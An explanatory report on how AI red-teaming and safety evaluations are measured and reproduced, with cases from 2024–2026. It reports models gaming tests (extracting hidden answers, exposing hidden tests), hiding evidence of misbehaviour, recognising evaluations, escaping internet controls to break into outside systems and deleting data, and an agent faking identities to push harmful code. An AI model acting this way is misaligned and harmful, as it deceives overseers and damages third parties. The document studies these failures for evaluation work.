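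Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone can achieve by sending 160 plain requests, with no attack method, to an older Meta model 50 times each. Under one favourable setting, 83% of the requests got at least one answer that counted as a success. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so this comparison is not exact either, but any new method should have to beat plain repetition as a baseline.

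The same 160 requests also illustrate a failure of validity. Their designers meant each request to break AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests about political activities, answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline and answering two would be clearly acceptable. The original study had reported success rates above 80% in this category for two OpenAI models and presented them as a weakness, but the models may mostly have been answering permissible questions.

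### How judge errors distort the rate

The judge decides which attempts succeeded, and its mistakes go straight into the result:

reported rate = true rate × share of violations caught + (1 − true rate) × share of acceptable outputs wrongly flagged

If 2% of outputs are true violations, and the judge catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the reported rate is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.067, or 6.7%. This is more than three times the true rate, and 73% of the flagged outputs are acceptable. If an update then halves the true rate to 1%, the reported rate falls only to about 5.9%, which makes the update look much less effective than it is.

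An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can calculate the true rate from the flagged rate: (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02. The result is sensitive to small changes in those error rates. If the judge actually flags 4% of acceptable outputs rather than 5%, the true rate is 3.1%, and if it flags 6%, the true rate is 0.8%. To estimate a 5% error rate to within one percentage point, people would have to check about 1,800 acceptable outputs.

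A judge's mistaken flags distort results more when only the best of many tries counts. A judge that flags 5% of acceptable outputs at random would find at least one "success" in 100 tries on more than 99% of goals, even against a system that never broke a rule. The competition's organizers reduced this risk by having a program check whether the agent had taken the harmful action in 39 of 41 scenarios.

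If a judge had the same error rates on every system, its results would be wrong but would usually still rank the systems correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues show that unequal error rates can make the ranking wrong too. In their example, two systems each break their rules half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of outputs from both. But it misses more violations by the first system and wrongly flags more outputs from the second, so the reported violation rates are 46% for the first and 60% for the second.

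In published results, changing the judge has reversed which of two models looked safer. Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) scored their attacks with two judges. The rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the language model judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. A developer could use these results to argue that either model was safer, which is why Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method.

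### Effort and stopping rules

A stopping rule can bias the success rate even if the judge is perfect. If each of a tester's attempts has a 10% chance of success and she always makes 50 attempts, her success rate will average 10%. If she instead stops at her first success and divides one by the number of attempts, her reported rate will sometimes be 100% and sometimes 3%, and will average about 26%. A team that moves to a new goal after each success has a similar problem if it averages the rates for each goal.

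Skill also varies so much that a few people can shape a result. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked, with small changes, across several models and goals. Four people each contributed one whole family, and some models would have looked safer if those four had not taken part.

Attempts by the same person are not independent, because a good tester learns from each answer. Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec, therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial. An evaluator who treats an expert's 100 attempts as 100 trials will report far too narrow a margin of error. Measuring the real margin takes several campaigns by different testers who don't share what they learn.

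Kaur also explains why a high success rate does not make a red team informative. Suppose a team finds a serious flaw in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. It is then nine times as likely to find nothing in an acceptable model as in an unsafe one. If it instead finds a serious flaw in 85% of acceptable models, it is only 1.5 times as likely to find nothing in an acceptable model. These percentages are invented, and evaluators seldom measure the real ones.

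An evaluator can estimate the 90% with a positive control, a model known to have the flaw, similar to the deliberately misbehaving model in Anthropic's alignment audit of Mythos Preview. The other percentage is harder to estimate because someone has to establish that a model is acceptable before the team attacks it.

### Human, public and automated red teaming

Red teams of experts, members of the public and programs differ in how much of their work another team can repeat.

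| Kind of red teaming | What another team can repeat | What will probably change |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | The instructions, hours, access and successful attacks | The testers' ideas and skill. Experts who return also remember their first attempt |
| Public competition | The website, goals, prizes and judging | Who enters, which goals they choose and what they learn from one another |
| Automated | Every attack, if the attacking model and its settings remain available | The results, once someone uses a different attacking model |

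Automated red teaming is the easiest kind to repeat, but its success rate still depends on the attacker. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 automated attacks on one fixed computer system. The share that fully succeeded ranged from 25% to 85%, depending on which model led the attack. Claude's rate was 61%, partly because the harness did not retry when Claude's service was overloaded.

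The study recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of attacker and target. That is low, because if 15 of 30 runs succeed, the true success rate could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

Fixed attacks also go out of date. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, helped analyse a large red-teaming competition. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that human competitors better represent real attackers, who keep adapting to their targets. It suggests that the results can help users judge the risks of different models.

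The competition partly supports that suggestion. The organizers hid the models' names and listed them in a random order for each participant, and most models faced between 130 and 160 people. These are good protections, especially as staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are among the paper's authors. However, participants could choose their targets, and the organizers warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real use. Participants could also see the agent's whole conversation in advance, which real attackers usually can't.

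After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues ran a fixed set of up to 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Claude Opus 4.5 was still the most resistant, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been by far the weakest model in the competition, but 45% of the attacks succeeded against it, fewer than against Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) or Nova 1 Premier (51%). The comparison is also uneven, because the share of attacks originally developed against the model being tested varied. Only 44 came from successes against Opus, while weaker models contributed many more. A buyer can be fairly confident that Opus was the most resistant of the 13 models to these attackers, but much less confident about which model was the least resistant.

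Members of the public may disagree with experts about what counts as a failure. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, raises the question of who gets to define problematic behaviour. If a public panel and a company's policy team judge the same outputs by different standards, they can report different failure rates without either making a mistake.

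### Have separate teams tested the same system?

The most direct test of how much the team affects results would have several teams attack the same unchanging system with the same goals, hours and judge. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this with independent human teams.

Government institutes have come closest to producing comparable red-team results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three published joint exercises by an international network of AI safety institutes, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the last one. Nine public bodies took part, including ones from Kenya and the European Commission. In the half of the exercise that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, they tested the same two models as agents.

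The nine participants divided the work between them. Singapore ran the main tests from a shared set of tasks, France and South Korea ran variations, and participants translated the tasks and analysed the answers in their own languages. If a model passes less often in Korean than in French, it may be less safe in Korean or the Korean markers may be stricter. Having every team mark a common sample in English would help to separate the two explanations.

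Seah and colleagues also measured how often people disagreed with two language models that judged the same answers. The people could consult the models' verdicts while marking, which may have drawn them towards agreement and made the models look more reliable as judges than they are.

A proper comparison can be smaller than this. Three teams could each attack two frozen versions of the meal planner, in random order and without talking to one another. Suppose their success rates against the first and second versions are 20% and 10%, 8% and 4%, and 30% and 16%. No single rate would mean much, but every team would have succeeded about half as often against the second version. That would be much better evidence that the update made the planner safer than one team's 20% and 10%. If the teams disagreed about which version was safer, the developer would know not to rely on any one team's results.

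### The unpublished report of 2024

Red-team results also have to be published before others can compare them. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST ran the exercise as part of its ARIA program, with the AI safety company Humane Intelligence. The targets included Meta's Llama model and Synthesia's tool for making video avatars. The researchers found 139 new ways to get past the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which reports on an investigation by WIRED.

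The organizers completed a report but never published it. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that this was to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had already been very difficult under President Biden. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment, so the reason for not publishing comes from unnamed sources. There is better evidence that the report was never published, because a participant who helped write it says so in the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025). NIST published a separate account of the ARIA pilot in November 2025.

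Without the report, outsiders can learn very little from the count of 139 findings. They can't tell how many attempts were made, how the findings divided among the systems, how many were variations on one weakness, or who decided what counted as a finding. Company representatives attended and may have fixed some of the problems, but other organizations that had built products on Llama could not learn from the report.

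The researchers had also tested NIST's own list of AI risks and reportedly found some categories too vague to use. That finding would have been safe to publish and could have helped every later red team that relied on the list. If some of the attacks were dangerous, the organizers could have shown those to vetted reviewers and released the rest.

### What a red-team report should contain

Developers' reports often omit even basic counts. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. A useful report adds the following to the record that any evaluation needs.

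| What to report | Example for the meal planner |
|---|---|
| Goals and definition of a violation | 40 goals. A violation is a recipe with an ingredient the user has ruled out |
| Testers and incentives | Six dietitians and six security testers, paid by the hour |
| Instructions and access | The full instructions. Testers used the public chatbot and could not see its hidden instructions |
| Effort and stopping rule | 50 attempts at each goal, continuing after a success |
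| Both success rates | 60 of 2,000 attempts (3%) and 14 of 40 goals (35%) |
| Judge errors | People confirmed all 60 successes. They also checked 400 of the 1,940 outputs that the judge had passed and found four violations |
| Positive control | Five of six separate campaigns found a weakness that the developer had planted |
| Gaps | Nobody tested advice on diabetes |

Accounting for the entry on judge errors would raise the rate from 3% to about 4%, since four missed violations in 400 outputs suggest about 19 in all 1,940. None of the entries reveals a working attack, so secrecy is a poor reason to omit them. Where the instructions are dangerous, Feffer and colleagues suggest describing their main features, such as their length and whether they include examples.

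### Is red teaming only meant to find failures?

Many red teamers would object that their purpose is to find failures so that developers can fix them, not to produce comparable results. A security tester who finds an unlocked door doesn't calculate what percentage of doors are unlocked.

Chouldechova and colleagues accept much of this. They exempt red teaming used as an "existence proof" that a failure is possible.

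Kaur's calculations support the objection for rare harms. Suppose a developer tries 520 independent prompts to learn whether a model misbehaves on 0.1% of prompts or only 0.05%. Finding no failures multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, while finding one multiplies them by 1.54, so the single failure is stronger evidence. For more common harms, with candidate rates of 1% and 0.5%, finding no failures is more informative than finding one, because failures should have been easy to find.

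But the objection holds only for teams that claim just to have found certain failures. A developer that announces "our red team found no serious problems", or that a new model resists twice as many attacks as the old one, is claiming something about how often or how easily the system fails, and that claim needs a preregistered count on new conversations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that failing to find a risk does not show that the risk is low, especially when the team had little time or access. Even if 520 independent prompts produce no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.57% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a chatbot that answers a million such prompts a day would fail more than 5,000 times daily.

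## Does the same test give the same result twice?

An automated test can give different results when it is repeated, even though it has no human testers whose skill or patience can vary. Anyone with access to the meal planner could send it the same 520 prompts again and have the same program mark the answers, and the number of failures could still change. Two laboratories that believe they are running the same test can report scores several points apart.

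### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often the software picks an unlikely token. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most probable one.

Evaluators can't easily predict how temperature will affect a score. In the joint exercise of July 2025, government institutes tested two models on hacking puzzles. Seah and colleagues report that when the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, one model tried more than twice as many different commands on one set of puzzles, and its average score fell by 39%. The other model was much less sensitive to temperature, perhaps because its other settings already ruled out the least likely tokens. South Korea's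 institute varied the temperature in safety tests of a third model and found no significant difference.

Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the shared guidance of the institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Computers round the results of their calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. A company's servers handle many customers' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the numbers are added. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

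Evaluators can also test different systems without knowing it. Two companies may offer the same model, but one may store its numbers with fewer digits to save memory, or allow only shorter conversations. A developer may also update a model without changing its name, as happened to the team planning a cybersecurity trial. These differences can shift many answers in the same direction, and an evaluator who repeats the test on the same servers the same afternoon won't notice them.

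### How much chance can move a score

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' hacking ability partly on simulated company networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up over previous frontier models". AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved at another point in its development, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

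If every attempt has the same chance of success and none affects the others, the uncertainty in a success rate *p* from *n* attempts is

standard error = √[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*]

The standard error is roughly how far the rate would typically move if AISI repeated the whole set of attempts. It is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.145, or 14.5 percentage points, for the first checkpoint and 15.5 points for the second. Treating the attempts as independent is more reasonable here than with human red teamers, as long as the model starts each attempt with no memory of the others.

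Analysts often take 1.96 standard errors on either side of the rate as a 95% confidence interval. This works badly for small samples. For example, a model that failed all ten attempts would get a rate of 0% with no uncertainty. Wilson's method, which suits small samples better, gives intervals of about 11–60% for the first checkpoint and 31–83% for the second.

Overlapping intervals don't settle whether two rates differ, so it is better to test the difference directly. Together, the two checkpoints succeeded in nine of 20 attempts. If they were equally good, the nine successes would fall at random between the two groups of ten, and a gap of three or more would appear about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37). Ten runs of each checkpoint are therefore not enough to show that the later one is better.

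Ten runs per checkpoint also can't rule out that one checkpoint is better than the other. If the true success rates were exactly 30% and 60%, that many runs would produce a significant difference at the 0.05 threshold only about 12% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 40 runs per checkpoint, according to the formula for comparing two success rates in the trial of laboratory novices.

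AISI also found that the newer checkpoint completed "Cooling Tower", another simulated network that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. If the first checkpoint had failed all of ten attempts there, combining both networks in one exact test would lower the p-value to about 0.07, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The three successes do prove that the newer checkpoint can complete Cooling Tower. AISI's broader point is sensible, since later versions of a model can change AISI's estimates, but the result on The Last Ones alone is weak evidence for it.

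Most benchmarks have many tasks, which makes the overall score steadier but leaves the individual results unreliable. Seah and colleagues tested two models ten times on each of 79 hacking puzzles. One model solved 45 of the puzzles (57%) in some attempts but not others, and the other model did the same with 39 (49%). An evaluator who ran each puzzle only once could have wrongly concluded that a model was unable to solve dozens of them.

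They concluded that ten runs were not much better than five. This is because going from one run to five cuts the part of the standard error that comes from random variation in the answers by 55%, while going from five to ten cuts what remains by only 29%.

More runs also can't make up for too few tasks. Suppose the meal planner always passes four of NIST's eight prompts and always fails the other four. An evaluator who ran the test 100 times would get 50% every time. But the score would still be based on only eight examples, so its standard error as an estimate of how the planner handles meal requests in general would be about 18 percentage points.

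### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The software around a model, called a harness, can change its score far more than chance does. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules a model has to work out for itself. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

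The Standard harness discards a model's reasoning after each move and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Where Astra succeeded with both, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

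Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large improvement. TNW admits that its launch coverage made the same mistake.

OpenAI had already objected to the Standard harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) reported that Sol solved all six levels of one game once its harness retained reasoning and condensed long conversations. On the public leaderboard, no leading model had got past the first level of that game. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, and trying several set-ups and reporting the best is one of the questionable practices that Leech and colleagues describe. But the objection has some merit, because a harness that discards reasoning may disadvantage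 some models more than others even though it treats them all alike.

Both of Astra's scores are valid. Someone comparing models from different companies needs the Standard score, since ARC Prize used the same software for every model. A customer who will use OpenAI's own software learns more from the adapter score. In a test of dangerous abilities, the higher score would matter most, because a capable attacker would look for the best harness. ARC Prize did well to publish both scores and their costs. The notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describe how the harnesses differ.

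### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

An evaluator can also get very different results from a single set of runs by changing the scoring rule. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do a software task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test, or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the problem. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it submitted unfinished work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests METR would mark it with.

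| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all: discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, even though all the estimates come from the same model and tasks. Each interval covers only the uncertainty under its own rule, so a reader who saw just the first row would think the horizon was very unlikely to exceed 40 hours.

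Counting cheating as failure assumes Sol would have failed the task without cheating, and counting it as success assumes Sol would have solved it. Discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model this capable. It would also bias the result if Sol cheated mainly on tasks it found hard.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, so it relied instead on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. From these it concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That conclusion may well be right, but it rests partly on the developer's evidence.

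METR also thinks the wording of the tasks and the prompts in the harness can affect how often a model cheats. A second team could therefore use METR's scoring rule and still get a different result because its instructions were more explicit about what was forbidden.

### What the joint exercises found

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean government AI safety institutes all tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model anyone can download, to measure how much their results differed. They met weekly and recorded their settings. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports their results on two benchmarks, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and SQuAD2.0 (a reading test that includes questions with no answer).

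| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

For GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and Singapore and the United States used the same examples. Their scores still differed by 6.5 points at first. The institutes shared their code and records and traced the gap to how each program extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much text the model could write. Either can lower a score, because the program may miss a correct answer or the model may reach the length limit before giving one.

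The standard error would not have revealed the problem. For the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, the formula gives the 0.5-point margin on the American score, and it would have given a margin of about 0.8 points on Singapore's first score, which had to be corrected by 6.3 points. If Singapore had worked alone, it could have rerun its test many times, got about 90% each time and published a precise but wrong result.

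The results on SQuAD2.0 differed by up to 9.4 points because the teams deliberately prompted the model in different ways. The American team spent longer refining its prompt, gave more detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step, while the other two teams used basic instructions without step-by-step reasoning. The institutes did not correct this difference, because the right amount of prompt engineering depends on whether the evaluator wants to know what a model usually does or the most it can do.

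A second exercise tested two models' safeguards in ten languages. Singapore ran the main tests, and Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) also describes three runs in English and two in Japanese. The participants judged these consistent enough to use a single run for the analysis, but they recommend multiple runs in every language next time. Their human annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

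For the hacking tests in the third exercise, in July 2025, the British, Australian and European Union teams agreed on common starting conditions: a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and the same two programming tools. Each team then changed one setting at a time. This design is better for measuring the effect of settings than for measuring how much teams' results differ when they try to do exactly the same thing.

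Most of the changes had little effect on success, and doubling the token limit led to almost no extra solutions. Faults in the test mattered more. One puzzle referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. Both models failed another puzzle in all ten attempts each, probably because the test computer couldn't download a file that opened normally in a web browser. Someone who saw only the results could take those 20 consistent failures as evidence that the models lacked a skill.

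The final report's detailed results show that higher temperatures hurt the model labelled E and barely affected F, but its summary of findings mistakenly reverses the two. Someone who read only the summary would choose the wrong temperature for both models.

In the other half of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Seah and colleagues ran 156 tasks once for each model and language. The better model passed 46% of tasks on average, and at that rate the standard error for one run is 4 percentage points. Differences of a few points between languages could easily be due to chance, and the researchers sensibly gave more weight to patterns of behaviour than to exact figures.

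### When the model recognizes the test

Some models notice signs that they are being tested, such as invented names or a tool that doesn't work like the real one. This is called evaluation awareness, and it can make even a repeatable result misleading. Suppose the meal planner recognizes the style of the evaluator's prompts and checks its recipes for them more carefully. It would fail on 1% of test prompts in every run but on 12% of customers' requests. More runs would make the evaluator more confident that the failure rate is 1%.

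In the English tests of the July 2025 exercise, Seah and colleagues found at least two cases in which one agent appeared to know it was in a simulation, and at least five for the other. Each agent was given 156 tasks, so the rates were at least 1.3% and 3.2%. One task was to invent a false identity and apply for a US Social Security number. The agent did so, described the task as an exercise and added a warning about using such simulations responsibly.

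In that case, awareness may have made the model look more dangerous than it is, because the model might have refused if it had believed the application was real. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test would look safer than it is. Evaluators therefore can't correct a score by assuming that awareness always pushes it in the same direction.

The percentages are minimums because they count only agents that revealed their awareness. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model may recognize a test without revealing it, and that researchers have no established way to measure this yet.

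The evidence from 2026 is more worrying but less exact. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, which also reasoned about its test environment, but did not report how often. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that people had caught such behaviour, but added that a future model with far fewer visible problems could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

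METR could read Sol's raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI says it avoids training the model on whether this text looks acceptable, because that could teach the model to hide its intentions. Reading the text helps evaluators find awareness of being tested that the final answer doesn't show, although a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour.

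An evaluator could measure the effect more directly by writing two versions of each meal request, one with obvious signs of a test and one resembling a real customer's message, and randomly assigning 200 conversations to each version. If the planner fails 4 times with the signs (2%) and 16 times without them (8%), the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because the planner might have recognized both versions as tests. The institutes are working on making such tests more realistic. *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*, by Singapore AISI and a partner, describes a later exercise with more realistic tasks, tools and environments.

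### What the remedies can fix

Repeated runs with confidence intervals are the easiest way to deal with random variation, and evaluators have little excuse for omitting them. An evaluator with a fixed budget should usually add more tasks once each task has been run about five times. But in a test like The Last Ones, which is a single long task, repetition is the only way to estimate the success rate.

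Testing a fixed version keeps the model from changing between tests. This is easiest with a downloadable model, though the first joint exercise shows that using the same model is not enough to get the same result. If the developer still serves the old version, AISI should rerun it alongside the new checkpoint, as in a repeated field study, using the same harness and token limit for both.

Full transcripts are the best protection against faulty tests and disputed scoring rules. They exposed Singapore's parsing problem, the misnamed file and Sol's cheating, and they let another team apply a different scoring rule without paying for new runs. But some transcripts may be suitable only for vetted reviewers. Reading thousands of them is slow, and programs that search them make mistakes. For instance, a search for "timeout" will find attempts that would have failed anyway.

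Shared harnesses prevent accidental differences like those in the GSM8K results. But a mistake in a shared harness affects every team that uses it, so close agreement between those teams is weaker evidence that their scores are correct than it seems. As a compromise, one team can run the full test with the shared harness while another runs a sample of the tasks with software it wrote itself. If the two scores on that sample differ by more than chance would explain, the teams can compare transcripts before either publishes.

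## How far may realistic tests go at the expense of consent and safety?

Evaluators make tests more lifelike so that the results will hold in ordinary use, but such tests can involve people who haven't agreed to take part. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether people with nut allergies act on bad advice from a meal-planning chatbot. Volunteers who know the recipes may be wrong will check every ingredient. If the evaluator instead posts the recipes in an allergy forum under an invented name, readers will behave naturally, and one of them may end up in hospital. Another team could repeat the study only by putting more people at the same risk.

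### The University of Zurich experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly tested AI on people using r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who reconsiders awards the persuasive reply a "delta". The researchers had AI models write replies, posted them from accounts that seemed to belong to people, and counted the deltas.

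The team's unpublished summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), argues for realistic testing. Earlier studies had found that AI could match or surpass people at persuasion, but many used paid participants who knew researchers were observing them. The team preregistered its study and randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply.

| Kind of reply | What the model had to work with | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
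|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Personalized | The post, plus the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model guessed from past posts | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Community-aligned | The post, plus training on replies that had earned deltas | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users, for comparison | | 3% | 2% to 3% |

Human users chose which posts to answer, which weakens the comparison between AI and human replies. Only the comparisons among the three kinds of AI reply were randomized. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only the 478 that were still there at the end. If posters who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, this exclusion made the AI look more persuasive. Profiling users from their past posts, the most intrusive part of the study, made no detectable difference to how persuasive the replies were.

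The researchers did not tell the users, the forum's moderators or Reddit about the experiment. The forum's rules banned AI-generated comments, and some replies included invented life stories. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. Their instructions to the profiling model, reproduced in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

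### What the ethics committee approved

The researchers wrote that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. The university told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. This advice was not legally binding, and the team did not fully follow the platform's rules.

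It is also unclear who was responsible. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports the university's account that the committee saw the plan in April 2024, the lead researcher left that September, and the experiment began only afterwards. The university therefore held the researchers responsible, but it had also told the moderators that the principal investigator had received a formal warning.

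The moderators told the forum's users about the experiment on April 26, 2025, and asked the university to block publication. The university at first replied that the insights were important, the risks were minimal and suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers had defended breaking the rules because of the topic's importance, but they then apologized and decided not to publish. The committee promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments.

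In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst explains when researchers may do without consent:

- The study carries only the sort of risk that people face in daily life.
- No other method can answer the question.
- The knowledge is worth the loss of consent.
- Researchers tell participants as soon as possible, explain why, and let them withdraw their data.

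Hurst thinks the false trauma therapist probably took the experiment out of the low-risk category. The second condition is more debatable. The researchers argued that labelling the comments as AI would have made the study unfeasible, which may be true, but that doesn't justify hiding the study from the moderators. Researchers who study a community also need permission from whoever is responsible for it, just as they would need a school administration's permission to run a study there.

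Hurst admits she might not have foreseen the false identities even if she had reviewed the plan. This is a general problem in AI field studies, because a committee approves the plan before the model has written anything. Researchers could show the committee real sample outputs and list claims the model must never make, such as that it has survived a crime.

### Can anyone repeat or use the results?

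The case for a replication is strong, because outsiders have only a short summary from an anonymous team. The Decoder reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or 7.7%, which is below all three rates in the summary. The difference may arise because The Decoder's rate is per comment and the summary's rates are per post, but nobody can confirm this without the data.

A direct replication would require deceiving another group of people. It might not produce the same result, because forum users who have heard about the experiment may now be more suspicious of strangers. Reddit has also improved its tools for detecting accounts like those used in the experiment, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

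The university's early argument for publication has some merit. Withholding the results does not undo the deception, and websites could use them to prepare for people who manipulate users for worse reasons. But publication would also reward the researchers for ignoring the forum's rules and encourage other teams to do the same. The choice is easier because the evidence is weak. The study is unreviewed and discarded 55% of its posts, so it is a poor basis for estimating how persuasive AI is, though it does give good reason to run a better study with consent.

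### When AI agents reached real systems

In 2026, several tests of AI models' hacking ability unintentionally affected outsiders. The evaluators had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. The models had got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They also reached a customer of another company, Modal Labs, and a user's account on a third service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on June 27, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue.

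OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic reported on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations in six of those runs. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner, they did. The rate was about one in 23,500 runs, so an evaluator who does 100,000 runs at that rate should expect about four break-ins.

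The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything. The Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticized the company for missing the earliest of these incidents for about three months. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) revealed a longer delay when it added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. It also disclosed that in one of the original three incidents, the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July post had mentioned access to several hundred rows of data, but no deletion.

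In August the UK's AISI reported on 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the 10 runs were not independent, and the share of runs with unsanctioned actions (8%) is a poor guide to the rate in other tests.

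| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned internet access | None | None | Open |
| What went wrong | The models got past the controls | Access was open by mistake | Agents used the access against outsiders |
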